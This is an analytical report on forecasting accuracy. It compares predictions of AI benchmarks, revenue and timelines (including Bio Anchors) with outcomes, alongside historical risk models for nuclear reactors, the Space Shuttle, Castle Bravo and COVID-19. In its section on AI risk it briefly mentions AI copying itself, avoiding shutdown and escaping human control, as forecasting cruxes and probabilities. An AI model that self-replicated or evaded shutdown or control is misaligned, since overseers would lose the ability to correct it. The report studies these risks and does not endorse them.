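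By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
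| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. Someone who started out undecided between them should now give more weight to the experts' views on AI progress. On the Olympiad question alone, the experts gave the true outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65, but that assumes the four results are independent. Language models improved faster than most people expected, which probably explains much of what happened on all four questions, so the weight of the evidence is well below 65.

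The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The experts also overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. They had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

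### Judgement against a trend line

The institute also compared the participants with two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either formula. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the formulas forecast, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate for AI test scores.

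The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but none that it beat the trend line. Taking the median cancels errors in different directions, but it can't remove an error that most people share, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

Researchers had some reason to expect that extrapolating trends would predict AI progress well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) cites a long-term study in which experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. It also notes that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular over long periods, even though nobody can predict individual breakthroughs.

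This counts against overriding a timeline model merely because its trend feels too steep. It supports the rest of the model much more weakly, because the formula in the tournament extended a measured quantity by a few years, while a timeline model also depends on an assumption about what level of performance would be enough to automate a programmer's job.

### Forecasts of 2025

A different group predicted AI test scores more accurately. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. They found the survey mainly through social media and the newsletter of its publisher, AI Digest. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, worked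 with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to grade the answers.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
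| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Every median was closer to the result than the starting score was, and two were almost exact. But the FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. That model raised the best score from 2% to 24%, so some respondents knew about most of the jump before they answered.

People's reasons for their Cybench forecasts resemble the clinicians' reasons for overriding a formula. Some respondents didn't extend the existing trend because they felt the test was hard. Others reasoned that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, since skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. That was a specific and plausible reason to forecast below the trend, but the score still reached 82%.

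On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the respondents' forecasts were too high. They argued that companies were training their models to do well on the test, and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI's grader thought these arguments were broadly right and couldn't fully explain why scores had stopped near 80%. *AI 2027* also predicted too high a score on this test, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

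The respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside these tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold even from the correct starting figure. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

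People have overestimated AI progress on some measures and underestimated it on others, and the direction of the error has changed over time. An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. In 2025, forecasts of economic indicators were too low instead. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report, came third of the 421 respondents. She reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue.

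### Forecasts of 2026

Most forecasts for 2026 can't be graded until the year ends, but a few already have a clear result. One of Cotra's forecasts can be used to compare judgement directly with a trend. In January 2026, the best AI system could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert five hours. This time horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that progress had recently sped up, so she forecast 24 hours.

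A month later, METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, replaced her forecast with a guess of more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

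If a working week means 40 hours, the trend was too low by at least a factor of two. Cotra was right to go above it, but on a logarithmic scale her adjustment covered only about a quarter of the gap. Her second guess now looks more likely to be too high than too low. This case involves one forecaster and one quantity, and METR changed its set of tasks during that time, so it is weak evidence of how people adjust trends in general. But it shows that extrapolating a trend can also fail when the trend speeds up.

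Larger groups were no quicker to notice the change. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest tasks AI could complete with 80% success took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5, or a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours.

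The panel also underestimated AI in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the experts' median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and about a 20% chance by 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

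The 20% may understate what the panel thought AI could do. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises a solution only after it has been published for at least two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he put the chance for 2027 at 2% almost entirely because of this rule. His forecast will probably score well, even though it gave little indication that AI would solve two of the problems in 2026.

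In January, Cotra had also listed five practical tasks that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five that she thought it probably wouldn't. She reviewed them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) and judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, where several systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's Olympiad and others had settled more than a dozen open research questions. Progress in logistics was roughly on schedule, and no AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests on its own.

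Other close observers were repeatedly surprised in the same direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that two new coding models were significantly better than its author expected, and that the next one was still better than expected after the author had raised their expectations. By Carlsmith's averaging rule, a forecaster's surprises should balance out over time. A few surprises in one direction can be bad luck, but a long run of them suggests that the forecaster is adjusting too little.

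### Why this doesn't settle how dangerous AI is

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so others cannot settle how large the risk is by deferring to the best forecasters. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

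The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an attempt to find out why people disagree so much about the danger of AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to identify where they differ. Eleven participants were concerned about AI and eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median concerned participant spent 31 hours on reading, forecasting and discussion, while the median sceptic spent 80.

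At the start of the debate, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Little of even that small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

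Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming doesn't seem to explain it either. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%, yet their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than 150.

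The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. These starting points are close to the two comparisons Alexander contrasted. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting. The groups nearly agreed on the probability of extinction or other severe harm over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

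The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Forecasters have mostly been graded on near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which did not seem to be strong cruxes.

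The institute chose these participants because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is not typical of experts in general. The experts in the 2022 tournament were not a random sample either. According to readers of the tournament report, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup.

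Intuitions about very small risks also depend on the format in which people give them. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds (one in so many) put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such probabilities. But the sceptics' 0.12% is small enough that the effect could matter, and nobody had tested them for it.

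In January 2026, Cotra put the chance of AI escaping human control beyond recovery by the end of the year at 0.5%. In August, many of her milestones were arriving early, but she did not think this automatically meant she should raise her estimates of extreme outcomes. She had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI to reach.

Waiting will provide little evidence about which group's estimate of catastrophe is more accurate. If the concerned group's 20% is spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, it implies about a 97% chance of avoiding catastrophe in any given decade, while the sceptics' estimate implies nearly 100%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore raise the odds that the sceptics are right by less than 3%.

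## Risk models in engineering and epidemiology that events tested

Engineers and epidemiologists also estimate the chances of disaster, and sometimes the disaster comes soon enough to test the estimate.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s, American nuclear officials generally believed that a reactor had about a one in a million chance of a major accident in any year, a number based mostly on judgement. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts in 1957 and put the chance of the worst accident in that range, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

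Attempts to calculate the risk had gone badly. In the mid-1960s one contractor worked from the short operating record and could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate put the probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. The Commission's staff thought both estimates were useless. General Electric later put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the Commission, called this "nonsense". Other experts put the chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

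In 1972 the Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to make a better estimate. His team used fault trees, diagrams that work back from a failure to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Suppose a reactor needs at least one of two pumps for cooling, and each pump fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if the pumps share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the reactor loses its cooling about 11 times in 10,000. Engineers call the shared fault a common-cause failure, and a calculation that omits such faults can greatly underestimate the risk.

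Rasmussen gave the Commission a rough figure of one in a million in May 1973, before his team had built many fault trees. The draft study of August 1974 put the yearly chance of a core melting at one in 17,000 per reactor, about 60 times higher than he had expected. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, whereas designers had concentrated on huge pipe breaks.

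Critics of the final 1975 report, WASH-1400, had the opposite intuition and thought its risk estimates were too low. Its executive summary compared reactor accidents with plane crashes, whose frequency is well known. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE International, the summary also claimed that a person was more likely to be hit by a meteorite than harmed by a reactor accident. In 1977 Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that Rasmussen had probably underestimated both the probability of an accident and its consequences.

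The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. They found faults in its inputs (too little data), structure (poor treatment of common-cause failures) and calculation (wrong statistical methods). Other faults made the risk look too high. For example, the study gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident. The electricity industry's research institute replied, in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, that the study had probably overstated the risk and had at worst understated it by a factor of less than four.

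The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disowned the executive summary in early 1979. Two months later, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. *The Reactor Safety Study*, published by the commission, credits Rasmussen's team with foreseeing that small leaks and operator error could contribute significantly to the risk of a meltdown.

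An agency's history of its own work might exaggerate this success, but Lewis and colleagues had recorded the same finding six months before the accident. They complained that the regulator's priorities did not adequately reflect the study's finding that small leaks, human error and routine disturbances were important. The study therefore deserves credit for identifying neglected dangers, although Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by its dismissal of fires and earthquakes.

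The accident was a much poorer test of Rasmussen's core-melt probability. Suppose American reactors had run for a combined 500 years by then. The chance of at least one core melt in that time would be 0.05% at his earlier guess of one in a million per reactor per year, 2.9% at his calculated figure of one in 17,000, and 63% at one in 500. Three Mile Island was therefore strong evidence for his calculation over his earlier guess, but it was also evidence for a much higher figure over his calculation. It did not support the narrow uncertainty range that Lewis and colleagues had criticised.

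### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000, while the working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. In January 1986, the Challenger broke up, killing seven people. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

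The engineers' figure was close to an estimate based on earlier rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable with the technology of the time. Each Shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

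NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 came from engineering judgement, not from a model of this kind. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* reports that NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress after the accident that the agency had reached its "design objective" of one booster failure in 100,000 uses without calculations. A federal safety panel had estimated 1 in 1,000 from the record of 1,903 launches and told NASA that it could not stretch the data to match the agency's figure. Feynman noticed the same confusion between a goal and an estimate in a NASA document stating that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

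NASA had also overridden calculations it had paid for. Harry Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, describes a contractor's study that found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters. Its sponsor at NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers found no quantitative justification for the change and thought the record suggested a rate of about 1 in 100.

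The managers had reasons to distrust such calculations. They argued that designs had improved and that engineers built extra safety margins into rockets that carried people. They also remembered Apollo, which landed six crews on the Moon and lost nobody in space. According to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, one NASA analysis had given the Moon programme less than a 5% chance of success, and the agency's head had stopped such work because "the numbers could do irreparable harm". Silveira told Congress that the estimates had been so pessimistic that NASA "threw away the study".

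Jones thinks Apollo succeeded because its engineers knew how dangerous it was and worked obsessively to make it safer. If so, a high risk estimate can be right when an analyst makes it and look wrong later because people reduced the risk. NASA's managers concluded that statistical estimates were too pessimistic, and they applied that belief to the Shuttle, whose crew had no means of escape during launch. After the accident, NASA's chief engineer still put the risk at 1 in 100,000, "based on engineering judgment".

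A formal model also contributed to the false confidence. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, and NASA used an equation to predict how deep the erosion would go. The equation assumed that erosion rose with the 0.58 power of the heat, because that power best fitted data from a similar material. Some measurements were twice the fitted value and others half of it. Feynman wrote of the model, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" Officials also concluded that they had a safety factor of three, because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test. But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied between flights.

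NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of flight experience to estimate retrospectively the risk at different stages of the programme. The estimated risk barely fell over the first 25 flights but had fallen almost tenfold by the end, mostly after the two accidents. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, cites the estimates as reported by the newspaper *Florida Today*: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16 and 1 in 90 at the end.

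If those figures are right, even the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights. But the retrospective model is uncertain too. It implies NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and it lost one. If the model were right, the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 25%, so the record doesn't confirm the model or rule it out.

### Castle Bravo

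Ord and colleagues use the Castle Bravo bomb of March 1954 as their example of a faulty model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 or so. They follow the usual explanation, which is that the designers ignored lithium-7. This form of lithium produces tritium, a fusion fuel, when fast neutrons hit it.

That account is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report new calculations at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, showing that lithium-7 reactions did not add very much to the yield. At their request, colleagues at the rival Livermore laboratory checked the result with their own software and got a similar answer.

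The lithium story was believable because the designers' treatment of lithium-7 really had been crude. In a paper published on the day of the test, a Los Alamos physicist estimated how readily lithium-7 produces tritium at about a seventh of the modern value, though the estimate covered only one of the ways this can happen. By July the laboratory had raised its estimate more than sixfold. But a real fault in a model need not be the one that caused its error. Bates and Chadwick suspect other parts of the calculation, perhaps the equations describing how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, and say that the true cause may never be known.

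The fault seems to have affected more than one test. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article that repeats the lithium explanation, reports that a later test, Castle Romeo, yielded 11 megatons, triple the predicted yield.

Bravo is a weak example of intuition beating a model, because there is little sign that anyone's intuition did much better. According to the hobbyist website Sonicbomb, J. Carson Mark, who led the laboratory's theoretical division, had speculated that Bravo could "go big", by as much as 20%. If he did, his hunch was in the right direction but would have raised a forecast of 6 megatons only to about 7. The people best placed to doubt the calculation had learned from similar calculations and a handful of tests, so their intuition was hardly independent of it.

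### COVID-19

In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, simple arithmetic was much more alarming than common sense. On 9 March 2020, President Donald Trump pointed out that flu had killed 37,000 Americans the year before, while the new coronavirus had killed 22. But American deaths doubled about every three days that month, and only eleven doublings would take 22 past 37,000. The death toll passed 37,000 within six weeks.

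The biologist Liz Specht published a calculation of this kind in the same week. She assumed that 2,000 Americans were infected, several times the number diagnosed, and that infections would double every six days. Nine doublings take 54 days and turn 2,000 into about a million, so she expected a million cases around the end of April. Confirmed cases passed a million on 28 April.

The close match was partly luck. Specht was estimating all infections, and many more people had caught the virus than had tested positive. Infections also grew faster than she assumed until people began staying at home. Her warning that patients could fill the country's hospital beds in May did not come true. A fixed doubling time can't describe a whole epidemic, because people change their behaviour and fewer remain to be infected, but it worked well enough for the first few weeks. Doctors had already watched cases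 double repeatedly in China and Italy, and they understood the mechanism. Kokotajlo uses similar arithmetic to estimate when AI will automate coding, but the five-month doubling time is a guess.

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, made the opposite mistake. On 26 March it forecast about 81,000 American deaths over the next four months, with a range of 38,000–162,000. It had fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths, and at first relied on Wuhan to estimate how soon deaths would peak after a lockdown. By 8 April, with more data, it had cut the forecast to about 60,000 deaths by 4 August and narrowed the range to 31,000–127,000.

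Many epidemiologists distrusted these forecasts because the model did not represent people infecting one another. Its curve was symmetrical, so it predicted that deaths would fall as fast as they had risen, whatever people did after the peak. In Italy and Spain, deaths were already falling more slowly than that. The American total passed 60,000 before the end of April. In May the institute added a model of transmission and raised its forecast to about 134,000, but the total had passed 150,000 by early August.

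The error was in the model's structure, so new data couldn't correct it. The researchers kept fitting the data to the same shape, and the forecast range narrowed until it no longer included the eventual toll. The epidemiologists who felt the number was too low could also name the missing mechanism and say which way it would push the forecast, as in the broken-leg case.

### How much one disaster can test

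The Challenger accident came on the Shuttle's 25th flight. Each estimate of the risk implies a different chance of at least one loss by then:

| Risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% |
| 1 in 10 | 93% |

The accident was nearly 900 times more likely under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 than under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, so it is very strong evidence against the managers' estimate. It was only about four times more likely at 1 in 10 than at 1 in 100, so a single disaster can discredit a tiny probability while providing little evidence about which larger one is right.

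A run of successes is even weaker evidence. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, NASA had a 79% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. Those flights gave managers almost no reason to prefer their own estimate to the engineers', although officials treated earlier successes as evidence of safety.

Even a disaster is weaker evidence when someone picks the case because the disaster happened. Suppose analysts correctly estimate that each of 1,000 dams has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. On average, one dam will fail each year, and the estimate for that dam will seem wrong even though it was correct. Anyone who collects famous failures will find many low estimates that seem wrong and few that seem right, because people rarely write about dams that held. These four cases therefore can't show how often a doubter is right to reject a model.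 As with Meehl's overrides, that would take a list of models and doubts compiled before the results came in.

Alarming estimates are harder to evaluate than reassuring ones, because people may act on them. Apollo's engineers worked to reduce the dangers, and Americans stayed at home before the hospitals filled. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, observers can't tell from the outcome alone whether the model was wrong or the warning helped to prevent it.

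## The Bio Anchors forecast of when transformative AI would arrive

Nobody can yet compare a forecast of transformative AI with the outcome, as engineers could with the Shuttle estimates after an accident. But researchers can compare the forecast's inputs with what has happened since. The best-documented forecast to check this way is Bio Anchors, a report Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median date for it was around 2050, which many forecasters now think is about twenty years too late.

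### From the brain to a date

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and when that much would become affordable. Training computation is usually counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them.

Nobody knew how many operations a transformative system would need, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, called "anchors", and gave each a weight. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research lists the weights in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022).

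| Anchor | What training is assumed to take | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network on tasks that last seconds | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, on tasks that last hours to weeks | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, on tasks that last years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
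| Evolution | The computation performed by all animals' brains over evolutionary history | 10% |

The remaining 10%, as Epoch AI explains in a summary of the report, covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs 10²⁴ in 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds), which is only ten times the number used to train GPT-3.

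The horizon anchors give much higher figures because artificial networks need far more examples than people do. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says the report uses round figures of 10¹⁶ operations a second and 10¹³ training updates. If each update requires one second of activity, training takes 10²⁹ operations. If the network must act for twelve days, or about a million seconds, before it learns whether it did well, training takes 10³⁵ operations, twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3.

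Three trends would close the gap. Cotra expected a dollar to buy twice as much computation every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years. She also expected developers to spend much more on each training run. For each future year, she worked out how much effective compute the largest training run could use and added up the weighted chances that it would be enough. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Strictly, these are the dates by which enough computation would be available. Hobbhahn thought it might take up to four more years for someone to build the system and for it to affect the economy.

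Cotra announced the work in a post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), where she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and that she had not pinned down many of the inputs. One reader of the post compared the framework to the models climate scientists use, and thought everyone should base their own forecast on some version of it. For example, someone who believed that data would be scarcer than computation could enter a higher requirement and see how the forecast date changed.

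Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the model's median of about 2050 was roughly her all-things-considered view at the time. The forecast conflicted with the intuitions of the model's critics rather than her own.

### What the critics said

Yudkowsky thought the method could not work, partly because he had seen similar ones fail. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations a second and predicted human-level AI by 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match it. Around 2006 someone else estimated the computation in all of evolution at about 10⁴³ operations and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's report used the same flawed method with a different biological quantity.

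He argued that computers and brains might differ as much in how they use computation as in how they use energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thought the relevant quantity was how much computation AI needs given what researchers know, and that nobody can graph how that knowledge grows. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 also fits a rule he cited, attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away.

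His second claim was that the forecast date was too late. Researchers look for methods that need less computation, so over thirty years they would probably find one that made Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Yudkowsky gave few dates himself, though he had bet at even odds, not entirely seriously, that AI would end the world by 2030. He conceded that his two claims were separate. If biology is almost no guide to when AI will arrive, a biological estimate could be either too early or too late.

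The blogger Nostalgebraist instead argued that the model's apparent complexity hid its dependence on one or two inputs. The main one was Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of computation. The model gave a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100 with all of the expected hardware improvement, and 34% with none. Nostalgebraist added that the 34% figure depended on Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, which rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

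Hobbhahn accepted the framework but changed many of its inputs. He assumed faster algorithmic progress, gave the genome and evolution anchors much less weight, and assumed that AI would need less computing power than the brain. His median forecast was 2036. He also thought the model's uncertainty was too narrow, because it used a single number rather than a range for the rate of progress in hardware and in algorithms.

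In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, the economist David Roodman objected to how Cotra combined the anchors and contrasted her method with a precision-weighted average like the one Amodei derived for GiveWell. That average would treat the anchors as noisy measurements of one quantity, whereas Cotra's weighted mixture treats them as rival hypotheses, of which perhaps one is right, and keeps their full spread. The mixture seems the better choice here, since a lifetime of thinking and the whole of evolution are not two measurements of the same quantity.

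### How the inputs turned out

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compares Cotra's inputs with measurements by Epoch AI from 2020 to 2025. Alexander takes much of the comparison from John Crox, who published a report card in 2025 on Tom Davidson's extension of Cotra's model. Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, so she more or less foresaw the huge data centres that AI companies have since built. She did not account for companies running each training job for longer, which made a smaller difference.

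Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was far too low. She assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly describes models becoming three times cheaper to develop each year. Overall, according to Alexander, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6-fold.

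If AI developers need twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute, getting there would take about 22 years at the assumed rate (12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6)) and about 12 years at the observed rate (12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7)).

The figure of 3.6 doesn't fit Cotra's median, however. At that rate the gap closes 22 years after 2020, in 2042, which is about a decade too early. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the observed yearly growth in physical computation, so he may have used the same number for two different things. Davidson's model originally had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate the gap takes 30 years to close, which gives 2050. The table shows the results under each starting assumption when only algorithmic progress is corrected and when everything is corrected.

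| Assumed yearly growth | Original date | Algorithmic progress corrected | All growth corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 2042 | 2033 | 2032 |
| 2.5-fold | 2050 | 2036 | 2032 |

In both rows, correcting algorithmic progress accounts for most of the change. But if 2.5 is closer to what Cotra assumed, she also substantially underestimated the growth of physical computation, and blaming a single bad input slightly oversimplifies the error.

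Crox updated Davidson's model and got a date of around 2030 for AI that could automate the whole economy. Alexander credits this to growth figures measured by Epoch AI, but those figures alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated, largely by guesswork, that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That implied that full automation would take nearly four orders of magnitude less computation than Davidson had assumed.

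### How the weakest input went wrong

Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much computation the best freely available image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She knew of only one other systematic study, from 2013, which covered mostly older kinds of software and suggested a similar or slightly slower pace.

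She then used her judgement to lengthen the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image classification, but nobody could test ideas on a transformative AI that didn't exist. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in this step and expected some readers to adjust the figure the other way.

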